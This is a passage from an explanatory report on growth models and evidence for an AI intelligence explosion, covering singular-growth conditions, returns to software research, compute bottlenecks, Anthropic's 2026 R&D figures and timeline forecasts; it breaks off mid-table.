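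Making each step bigger doesn't change this. Capability can reach infinity in a finite time only if infinitely many steps fit into that time, so the generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough for the total to stay finite. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who argued that a runner can never finish a race because there is always half of the remaining distance to cover. Steps of a year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on meet the condition because they never add up to more than two years, but steps of a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on don't, because their sum grows without limit. The only other requirement is that capability grows without limit as the steps go on, which it can do even if each step adds less than the one before.

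Ord proves that singular growth requires both conditions, and that doing extremely well on one can't make up for failing the other. Two of his examples show how sharp the division is between singular and non-singular growth. In the first, which is not singular, the steps take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, and each multiplies capability A by 2^A. In the second, which is singular, the nth step takes 1 ÷ n^1.01 years, slightly less than in the first, and adds only 1 ÷ n to capability.

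However, the first process would matter far more to anyone living through it. If both start at 1, the first reaches a number with over 600 digits in little more than two years. The second reaches only about 70 after 50 years, and infinity after about a century. A proof that growth is singular shows that the model reaches infinity in finite time, but this may have little to do with growth over the next few decades.

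A falling doubling time is easy to mistake for a falling generation time. If a company releases a new system every six months, each with a larger percentage gain than the last, its doubling time shrinks towards zero, but its generation time stays at six months, so its growth can't reach infinity in finite time. Continuous equations don't distinguish the two, and Ord thinks this is why many models make singular growth look easier than it is. Once he accounts for discrete steps, super-exponential but non-singular growth becomes what he calls "the default".

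### Solomonoff's researchers

Solomonoff was one of the first to put an intelligence explosion into equations. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), he considered a community of computer scientists in which people keep adding artificial members. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles every four years if the community stays at its original size, and every two years if it is twice as big. As computing gets cheaper, people can add more artificial scientists, who make it cheaper still.

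How soon Solomonoff's equations reach infinity depends on the budget. They take 4.62 years if one year's spending, at the starting price, buys machines equal to the whole human community, 11.11 years with a tenth of that money, and 21.51 years with a hundredth. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because the falling price of computing makes up for most of the cut. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that his equations would fail near that point, and he thought their weakest part was the assumption that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. For the 11-year case, he considered it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold.

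Ord retells a simpler version that leaves out money, in which each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the last. The doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 months and so on, so each uses up half of the time remaining before speed becomes infinite at month 48.

If no doubling can take less than a month, the sixth doubling takes a month instead of about three weeks, and every later one also takes a month. There might be such a minimum because people need that long to manufacture and install the new chips, however fast the designers think. The table also shows what happens if the minimum is six months.

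| Month | Speed with no minimum | With a one-month minimum | With a six-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 36 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 42 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 45 | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| 46.5 | 32 | 32 | 8 |
| 48 | infinite | 64 | 16 |
| 60 | no value | 262,144 | 64 |

With a one-month minimum, growth settles into monthly doubling, an ordinary exponential that multiplies speed by 4,096 every year. Someone who had watched only the first three doublings could not have told which column growth would follow. That depends on the minimum, a fact about factories that the original model leaves out. Raising it from one month to six reduces the figure for month 60 by a factor of about 4,000.

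Ord thinks it very likely that the generation time has a minimum of some kind. The feedback loops in AI development range from decades for a new way of making chips, through months for a better way of training models, to seconds for improving the software around a finished model. The quickest loops change only a small part of the system, so their gains probably run out soon unless the slower loops keep up. Ord finds a path in four stages quite plausible. Capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research, then super-exponentially as AI shortens the generation time. When the generation time can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and it finally flattens out as the possible improvements run out.

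### Why a short record can't decide

Moravec's first attempt at these equations, *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), shows how late the warning can come. He assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, the result is Moore's law. In his most realistic version, people continue at that rate while computers also add knowledge in proportion to their speed, and computer speed reaches infinity.

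Suppose that people working alone would double the speed of computers every two years. In Moravec's model, nine years before computer speed becomes infinite, computers are only 5% faster than people alone would have made them. They are 55% faster three years before, and 3.4 times as fast one year before. For decades, anyone who fitted an exponential to the record of computer speeds would have been nearly right, and would have had no reason to expect anything else.

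Moravec soon decided that his assumption about knowledge was "surely too optimistic", because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete and searching through more knowledge takes more computing. He tried several weaker assumptions. If speed is proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential. If speed is proportional to the square of knowledge, perhaps because both the speed and the number of computers increase, knowledge again becomes infinite in a finite time.

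The opposite mistake is to assume that any rising growth rate leads to infinity. Ord imagines a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. Under the power law, this could only be the start of a path that reaches infinity in finite time. But if the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points each month, the measure will be about 310 times its original level after a year and will never reach infinity.

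Whether a path is singular depends on the total time all its future steps will take, which past data can't show. Ord therefore treats an elasticity above 1, measured over some range, as limited evidence that an explosion is under way, and an elasticity below 1 as limited evidence that it isn't. When the elasticity is close to 1, small measurement errors also lead to completely different forecasts. It would help to know whether the elasticity is rising or falling, and how much further companies can cut the generation time. Ord suggests that governments could require the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it. This is sensible because generation time is much easier to define than intelligence, and in these models it determines whether growth can reach infinity.

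### When the form supplies the conclusion

One computer scientist argued against an intelligence explosion using a toy model in which an AI does research at a rate proportional to its intelligence, and its intelligence depends on the total research it has done. If intelligence is proportional to the square root of that total, intelligence grows only linearly over time. Exponential growth requires intelligence to be directly proportional to the total. The computer scientist described this as having no diminishing returns at all and thought it unlikely.

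A reader objected that useful discoveries often bring a percentage gain. If every new trick makes a system 10% more efficient, a hundred tricks multiply its efficiency by about 14,000. If each trick instead adds 10% of the original level, a hundred make the system only 11 times as efficient. Moravec assumed the first rule in 1999, and in the computer scientist's model it leads to infinity. Both rules fit the phrase "no diminishing returns". People who argue in words may never notice that they mean different things by it, but they have to choose when they write an equation, which is the best reason for building such models. But anyone who sees only the final graph will probably mistake its shape for a discovery about AI, when it mostly reflects the choice between adding and multiplying.

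Some modellers choose their equation partly by its outcome. Sandberg found that published models in growth economics usually seem to avoid explosive growth by selecting equations that rule it out. One 2007 paper considers a history of knowledge plausible only if knowledge never becomes infinite at a finite date and was never zero at a finite past date. In the power law, any r above 1 breaks the first condition and any r below 1 breaks the second, so the paper concludes that knowledge must grow exponentially (r = 1). Sandberg objects that a highly simplified model doesn't have to hold for all time.

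Although Kurzweil is closely associated with the idea of the Singularity, he also rejected powers above 1, because he couldn't see how a finite world could contain infinite knowledge. He preferred double exponential growth, which A × log(A) gives. Sandberg notes that Kurzweil's model gives this growth only because computing resources grow at a fixed exponential rate, regardless of knowledge. If more knowledge also brought more resources, as seems natural, the model would be singular.

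A rule that excludes equations reaching infinity is reasonable for the end of the growth path, where nearly everyone agrees that those equations fail. It is a poor guide to the next ten years, because the excluded equations might describe those years well. The power law can mislead in the other direction, because under it a measured r of 1.1 implies infinity, although the measurement shows only that growth was accelerating at the time.

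Hanson complained in 1999 that people who write down equations for a singularity are trying to reinvent fifty years of research on economic growth. Some equations have singularities and some don't, and he advised starting with those that have best explained growth so far. His advice helps discard bad equations, but it rarely leaves only one. Hanson's own two fits to economic history matched the data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. People also did the research throughout that history, so it can't show which equation holds when AI does it.

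### A useful range

Several authors have fitted world population data to singular equations, which rise to infinity at a fixed date. In the best-known version, which Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published in 1960, the date was 13 November 2026. The population on that date was a little over eight billion. According to Sandberg, the population stopped following such curves after about 1970.

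Yet the curve did capture that, for most of history, the population's growth rate rose with its size, which no single exponential can describe. The economist Michael Kremer proposed that this happened because more people have more ideas, and better technology feeds more people. His equations also lead to infinity, but they account for the long acceleration. They stopped fitting the data when people began to have fewer children even as they grew richer, which the equations did not allow for.

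This is the usual defence of singular models, and it is a good one. Newton's theory of gravity also gives infinite forces when two points meet, and engineers use it anyway. Ord adds that a singular curve might fit AI progress for only a short time but over a very large range of capability. If progress flattens out only after a millionfold rise, the model would still describe most of that rise correctly, despite wrongly predicting infinite growth. But the equation doesn't show where its useful range ends. In 1960, the population curve had fit centuries of data, yet it would hold for only about ten more years. Anyone who uses a singular model of AI therefore needs a separate estimate of what will stop the growth, and when.

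Growth doesn't have to be singular, or even super-exponential, to be dangerous, as Ord's case of a lasting tenfold speed-up shows. In the power law, such a speed-up multiplies k by ten and leaves r unchanged, so someone who looked only at r would miss it. In Jones's equation with β at 0.9, growth slows down and takes 30 years to reach 1,024 times the starting level, while with β at 0.3 it is on its way to infinity and takes 4.7 years. But if k is ten times as large in the first case, growth reaches that level in only three years, sooner than in the second.

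## Estimating the feedback loop

A growth equation describes AI only once someone supplies values for its parameters, most importantly how much a rise in capability speeds up further progress. Several groups have tried to estimate this since 2025. Some of their estimates imply acceleration and others imply slowdown, partly because AI companies publish little data and partly because the groups measure different things.

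### What the models measure

Most of these models track the efficiency of AI software, meaning how little computation it needs to reach a given level of performance. Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring it by the computation needed to train a language model to predict text as well as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. This took about 700 times as much computation in 2019 as in 2026, so efficiency rose about 700-fold in seven years, or roughly 2.5-fold a year.

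Nobody can give a figure like that for intelligence, and Ord identifies two reasons. The first is that people disagree about what counts as intelligence. AI developers mostly score their systems on tests of many abilities, while the researcher François Chollet argues that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently, so a system that needed an enormous amount of training to get its high scores may not be very intelligent. The second is that even if everyone agreed on which of two systems was more intelligent, they would not know whether to call it twice as intelligent or 5% more so, and a growth equation needs that number.

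Efficiency avoids both problems because it is a ratio between two amounts of computation. It also converts directly into research labour, as in the version of Jones's equation where AI does all the research. But the workers in such a model become more numerous without becoming cleverer. Ord treats the result as something of a lower bound, because developers could also research ways to make AI more intelligent.

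Whether progress looks linear or exponential can depend on the scale used to measure it. In chess, a lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one. If a program gains 40 points every year, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against an opponent of fixed strength grow exponentially, by 26% a year.

The same thing can happen to any score. Suppose a system's capability in successive years is 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, which is super-exponential growth. The logarithm of the score (to base 2) is 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, which is exponential, and the logarithm of that is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, which is linear. Whether AI progress is super-exponential therefore depends on the choice of scale, which is arbitrary unless there is some reason to prefer one. But if progress is singular, meaning that the score goes to infinity in a finite time, then the logarithm of the score does too.

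### Measures that reach infinity harmlessly

Some measures can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. An engineer might describe a system's reliability by the share of tasks it gets right or by the number it completes per failure. As the share rises to 100%, the number per failure goes to infinity.

| Share of tasks done correctly | Tasks per failure |
|---|---|
| 99% | 100 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 |
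| 100% | infinitely many |

The last step is a vertical line on a chart of tasks per failure, but a rise of only a tenth of a percentage point on a chart of the share of tasks done correctly. Ord compares this to a coordinate singularity in physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the hole's edge, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the choice of coordinates, unlike the infinity at the centre, which remains when the coordinates change.

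METR's time horizon, one of the most widely used measures of AI capability, is somewhat like tasks per failure. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. A horizon of ten hours means that the system completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours. The system itself may need only minutes, and a ten-hour horizon doesn't mean that anyone can rely on it for ten-hour tasks.

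A simplified example shows why horizons can grow so fast. Suppose that every task is a chain of steps and that one mistake ruins it. A system that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a chain of 69 steps. If it gets 99.9% right, the chain can have 693 steps, and if it never makes a mistake, there is no limit. The system with 99% accuracy can manage only 22 steps if it needs an 80% chance of success. One mistake is less likely to ruin a real task, because a system can notice and correct it, but a small change in the error rate can still produce a large change in the horizon.

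An infinite time horizon would therefore mean perfect reliability on tasks like the ones in METR's set. Ord points out that a system with an infinite horizon might still be unable to learn on the job, learn from few examples or do creative work, and that another system might solve much harder problems with much less computing power. Singular growth would also require the generation time to shrink to zero, but the horizon measures a duration, not a speed, so its growth gives no reason to expect that. The steep rise in time horizons is good evidence that AI systems fail less often at long, well-defined tasks. AI research includes many such tasks, but nobody has established how much faster the research goes when the horizon doubles.

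### Returns to software research

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask what would happen if AI systems did all the research on AI software while the supply of chips stayed the same. Their answer depends mainly on the returns to software research, the ratio λ ÷ β in Jones's equation. As Ho and Whitfill explain in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), the returns are 1 if doubling the research input doubles the software's efficiency, and 2 if doubling the input quadruples the efficiency.

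Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains why 1 is the dividing line once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Each doubling of the total research done takes twice as much new work as the one before, and the AI workforce available to do it has grown in proportion to efficiency. The table assumes that twice as many AI workers do twice as much research.

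| Returns to research | Gain in efficiency when total research doubles | Time for the next doubling of research |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.3 times | 52% longer |
| 0.8 | 1.7 times | 15% longer |
| 1 | 2 times | the same |
| 1.2 | 2.3 times | 13% shorter |
| 3.6 | 12 times | 84% shorter |

Eth and Davidson compared how fast AI software efficiency and research effort have grown, and concluded that the returns could be high enough for a runaway loop. In a follow-up the same year, Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for these returns, with a central estimate of 1.2. The ends of that range, shown in the first and last rows of the table, correspond to a rapid slowdown and an extremely fast explosion.

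The range is this wide because the returns are a ratio of two growth rates, and researchers disagree about both. Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates of software progress that run from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to 10-fold a year, for everything that goes into a model. Estimates of staff growth at the leading companies run from twofold to threefold a year. Combining the slowest progress with the fastest hiring gives returns of about 0.4, and the opposite combination gives about 3.3. Averaging such figures provides little evidence about whether the true returns are above or below 1.

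Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) explains why better figures on software progress would not settle how likely an explosion is. Some earlier analyses relied on estimates of software progress that were too low, and correcting them makes an explosion look more likely. But the same analyses ignored innovations that help large models much more than small ones. If most progress comes from such innovations, software may not improve fast unless training runs keep growing, which makes an explosion look less likely. Epoch AI calls the evidence for this bottleneck shaky and sees plausible ways for automated researchers to get around it.

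Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of this dependence on scale, in which a model's capability is the computing power used to train it multiplied by the smaller of its software efficiency and that same computing power. With 100 units of computing power, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising efficiency further has no effect until the company buys more chips. They also suggest a more hopeful possibility, that developers may have found mostly large-scale improvements because they were building ever larger models and had no reason to look for other kinds.

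Eth and Davidson examine two further obstacles. Training a new system from scratch takes months, and experiments need a lot of computing power. They think there may be ways round both. For instance, AI researchers could make training faster. If the first run takes four months and each later run takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many runs fit into 40 months. Ord notes that Eth and Davidson do not expect such gains to continue for ever. If no run can take less than a month, the runs stop getting shorter after about 14 generations, which rules out singular growth.

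### Can thinking replace computing power?

A researcher who is short of chips can plan experiments more carefully, test ideas on small models or drop weak ones earlier. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. Inputs are substitutes if it is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, like cooks and ovens in a kitchen where most dishes need baking. The next table shows research output when computing power stays fixed, starting from a point where both inputs matter equally.

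| AI researchers | Output if the elasticity is 0.5 | If it is 1 | If it is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, no number of researchers can more than double the output. A software-only explosion would then require new ideas to become so much easier to find as research advances that a fixed team of people could set off an explosion without AI. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu consider this fairly implausible in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, so the elasticity matters a great deal.

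They estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the companies changed their mix of chips and staff as computing power became cheaper relative to wages. When they counted raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, which makes chips and researchers strong substitutes. When they counted "frontier experiments", the number of test runs a company could afford at the size of its largest models, it was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

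Invented figures show how the same records can support both answers. Suppose computation becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, while the largest models come to require a thousand times as much of it. A company that spends a growing share of its budget on computing seems to be switching to the cheaper input. But a full-sized experiment now costs a hundred times as much relative to wages, so the company is also spending a growing share on something that has become far more expensive, which buyers usually do when they can't manage without it.

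Which description is better depends on how much researchers can learn about a large model from a small experiment. Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two. They have better data for the description that uses raw computing power, but accounting for the size of training runs changed the result, which should not have happened if that description were correct.

Both estimates are uncertain. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently, the estimate of 2.58 fell to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, though not by a statistically significant amount. They also had no yearly record of how much computing power went into research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate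 based on such experiments could be "badly wrong" if it did.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. A constant error in the ratio would not affect Whitfill and Wu's results. But when two sources differ this much about one company in one year, it is hard to be confident that the ratio held steady at four companies for a decade.

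So the estimates don't settle whether a shortage of chips would stop an intelligence explosion, because the answer changes with the specification. Companies could find out by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a much cheaper survey asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

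### The strength of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues bring these pieces together in one condition. As in the earlier example of their method, they multiply the elasticities along the loop. If research effort combines people, AI workers and experiments into one quantity, the strength of the loop is

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability

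With human labour and computing power held fixed, progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 1% gain in software efficiency raises the capability of AI systems by 4%. Each 1% of capability adds 0.25% to research effort, so effort rises by 1%. If the return to research is 0.8, the extra effort makes the software another 0.8% more efficient. This is less than the initial 1% gain, so progress slows down. Now suppose that AI systems become more useful to researchers, so that each 1% of capability adds 0.4% to research effort. The 4% gain in capability then adds 1.6% to effort and 1.28% to efficiency, and progress accelerates.

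Rescaling capability does not affect the outcome. On a scale where the same improvement counts as a 2% rise instead of 4%, each 1% rise adds twice as much to research effort, and the two changes cancel out. Nobody therefore has to decide what a unit of intelligence is, but the measure must still rank systems sensibly and track the abilities that matter for research.

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts the results of many tests on one scale. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one unit above Claude Opus 4.7. Judging from past models, tripling software efficiency adds about seven units. On these estimates, the loop sustains itself if each additional unit raises AI research productivity by at least 15%.

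They compare this threshold with experience, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its coding agent in February 2025. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 units higher, and Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 units is about 9% per unit, which makes the loop's strength a little under 0.6. By this estimate, AI progress was not yet accelerating by itself.

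The gap between 9% and 15% may be understated, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure behind the 9% is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, or 2 to 4% per unit over the same 16 units. METR has also criticised this kind of evidence. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found problems with the sample size, questions and framing of an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff.

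On the other hand, 9% is an average over more than a year, and the return has been rising. If nearly all of the fourfold gain had come with the last eight units, each would have been worth about 19%, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on the same disputed growth rates as Eth and Davidson's returns. In the table, the fivefold growth in research effort is invented, and the other growth rates are among those that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

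| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Return to research | Gain needed per unit of capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 5-fold | 1.4 | 11% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The conclusion that the loop is too weak holds in three of these four rows. In the last row, it fails if the staff's fourfold estimate is right but holds if their real gain was threefold or less. Faster growth in research effort is quite likely, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding with AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

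The missing number can also be estimated from what companies spend. An older study implies that raising a model's capability by one unit is worth about as much as running 15 to 30% more copies of it. If companies divide their research budgets sensibly, the effect of one unit on research effort is this percentage multiplied by the share of the budget spent on running AI workers. Even with the 30% figure, that share would have to be at least half to reach the 15% threshold. No company has published its share. Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low, but it may not stay low for long, given the growth that OpenAI reported. This method does not rely on asking engineers how productive they feel, so it gives the calibration some independent support.

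The calibration also holds computing power fixed, although no AI company does so. Better AI brings in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data. When Cunningham and colleagues include these economic loops, they add the strength of those loops to that of the research loop, so a research loop with a strength of 0.6 could be part of a larger process that does accelerate. They leave the economic loops out of the calibration partly because they expect them to be slower. The 15% threshold therefore applies to software research sustaining itself, not to AI progress as a whole.

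### Narrow and broad capability

AI could get much better at improving AI without getting much better at anything else, and a single number for capability would not show this. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capability, which contributes to software research, from broad capability, which affects the rest of the economy. More efficient software improves both, but only narrow capability feeds back into the research.

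Suppose efficiency grows 10% faster after each doubling, but a given percentage gain in efficiency now raises broad capability by 20% less than it used to, perhaps because nobody has collected the data AI would need to learn the work of nurses or managers. Broad capability then grows at 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 times its earlier rate, so progress in most kinds of work slows down even though the feedback loop is accelerating.

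Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to come first in narrow capabilities, such as software and mathematics, where a computer can check the results. They add that narrow progress could lead to broader progress, since an AI trying only to raise its score on a test might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help it with almost everything. Patel similarly argues that narrow skill at AI research would lead to broad improvement.

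The same problem can arise within AI research, because AI may speed up only some of the improvements that a model needs. For example, a program that uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which the loop's strength rises above 1 for a while and then falls back. A single measurement above 1 would be important but would not show how long the acceleration would last.

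This distinction affects how to read every estimate so far. The Epoch Capabilities Index consists of test results, and the models of Eth and Davidson and of Whitfill and Wu track software efficiency, so any explosion they showed would be in test scores or efficiency. Ord likewise argues that even with unlimited computing power, current methods might not produce a system that excels at tasks where nobody has a clear way to grade the results.

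### Direct evidence from 2026

The models depend heavily on one unknown, the effect of AI on research effort, so direct measurements of that effect are especially valuable. Anthropic has published the most, but its figures measure different things. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same document's figure that each engineer merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reported in September an estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development, measured as a share of tasks. Anthropic's August risk report, summarised in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), measures the speed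 of research as a whole.

| What Anthropic measured in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | over 80% |
| Code merged per engineer per day | about 8 times the 2024 level |
| Staff's own estimate of their productivity | about 4 times |
| Share of research and development that Claude led | about 26% |
| Share that Claude did with full autonomy | none |
| Speed of AI research compared with no AI help | significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast |

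Only the last row measures something close to the quantity the models use, and its figure is much lower than the increase in code. Engineers can merge eight times as much code without learning eight times as much, because they still have to decide what to try, wait for experiments and interpret the results. If research speed is the right measure and it less than doubled over 16 units, each unit raised it by less than about 4.5%. The loop's strength would then be below 0.3, about half of what the staff's own estimate implies.

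The 26% figure is harder to convert into a speed. If the tasks Claude leads took no human time and nothing else changed, people would finish the remaining 74% in 74% of the time, and research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other tasks, or smaller, because people still supervise the ones it leads. But the rise from under 1% in February is too large to come from small differences in how Claude graded the work. Code, tasks led and reported productivity have all gone up, so AI contributes more to AI research than it did a year earlier by any of these measures, though the estimated size of the contribution depends on which one is used.

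None of these figures measures whether AI can produce the new ideas that research needs, and the studies that Cunningham and colleagues cite on this have mixed results. *Can LLMs generate novel research ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2025) found that AI-generated ideas for AI research were rated highly compared with human researchers' ideas. *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) found that LLMs had a range of weaknesses, both in research taste and in carrying out ideas.

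Cunningham and colleagues summarise the companies' own tests, which also gave mixed results. Models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program, but they often fail at complicated debugging. The ability to improve something that already exists may not be enough to invent its replacement.

A more direct test could supply the number that Cunningham and colleagues lack. Evaluators would need training methods that people had developed but not published, and a sequence of models with known scores on the capabilities index. They could ask each model to invent an equally good method, give it the same budget for experiments and record how much of the human method's gain it achieved. If they also measured how much research time the model saved a human team working on the same problem, they could estimate how much each additional unit of capability contributes to research and compare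 that with the 15% threshold.

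## Quantitative forecasts compared with conceptual reasoning

Until someone runs such a test, anyone who wants a date for an intelligence explosion has to work from existing numbers. The result is a quantitative forecast, which can later be scored against what happens. Good's deduction can't be scored this way, but his 1965 paper also gives a date, so people have combined conceptual reasoning with forecasting from the start. AI forecasters mostly extend a trend, simulate the process or ask experts for probabilities.

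### Extending a trend

People most often extrapolate from METR's time horizon at 50% success, which was about an hour in March 2025. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

A forecaster needs only a starting point and a doubling time to extend this trend. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows tenfold in a year, so the forecast for November 2027 is about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

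The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. METR rates each task by the average time of the people who completed it and treats that average as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed attempts, for tasks that few people tried and for tasks that nobody finished. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error shifts a forecast date by only about four months, the time the horizon takes to grow by that factor. More skilled people may have attempted the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time itself, but ErnestScribbler needs further data from METR to check this.

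Everyday research differs greatly from METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-based estimates of AI time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. At 80% success, the METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If both kinds of horizon doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of 18 months. Naam argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than that between June and October, which would make the delay longer. This record covers only four months, but it concerns the work that an intelligence explosion would have to speed up.

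### Simulating the process

In a simulation, the forecaster writes rules for how each quantity affects the others, and a computer applies them step by step. The best-known example is part of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that describes the arrival of superintelligence month by month, with two alternative endings. Kokotajlo and colleagues said they aimed for predictive accuracy. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later because AGI could arrive decades after 2027 but not decades before it.

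The scenario's timeline forecasters, chiefly Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does the coding in AI research far faster and more cheaply than people. The simpler of their two methods started from METR's horizon at 80% success, which was then 15 minutes. They judged how long the horizon would have to become, extended the trend to that point, and then moved the date earlier to account for AI's help with the research. They ran the simulation many times, drawing most of the inputs at random from ranges they had chosen, to produce a spread of dates.

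Their group, the AI Futures Project, later built a successor, the AI Futures Model. It forecasts an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group revised its forecasts several times in 2026.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
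| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April revision partly reflected new METR data and a shorter estimated doubling time. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo also cut the horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his estimated doubling time of four months, this judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months if the trend is exponential.

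By August the group was looking for alternatives to the time horizon, since nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would need an uplift of 20. These estimates put the automated coder in May 2028, because the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

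This forecast depends heavily on the current uplift, which is hard to measure. A METR study found values between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought they were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 moves the date to May 2029, and starting from 1.04 moves it to the spring of 2030.

### Asking for probabilities

Experts can also weigh everything they know and state a probability. In a debate that Patel published in late November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Erdil therefore considers a fast explosion possible but expects something much slower.

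In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Their deadline is a year earlier than Erdil's, so the two forecasts differ by more than their percentages do.

The outcome will be only weak evidence of whose forecast was better. Suppose a rival gives a 50% probability to the event to which Erdil gives 20%. If the event happens, the evidence favours the rival by 50 to 20, or 2.5 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence favours Erdil by 80 to 50, or 1.6 to 1. Weather forecasters can settle such a disagreement by comparing their forecasts over hundreds of days, but there will be at most one first intelligence explosion.

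### The assumption inside the curve

Every one of these methods relies on conceptual assumptions, which are easiest to see in a trend because it has few other inputs. The table illustrates this and is not a prediction. Both columns start from 27 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months. The doubling time stays fixed in one column, while in the other each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

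| Months after November 2026 | Horizon with a fixed doubling time | Horizon if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 86 hours | 90 hours |
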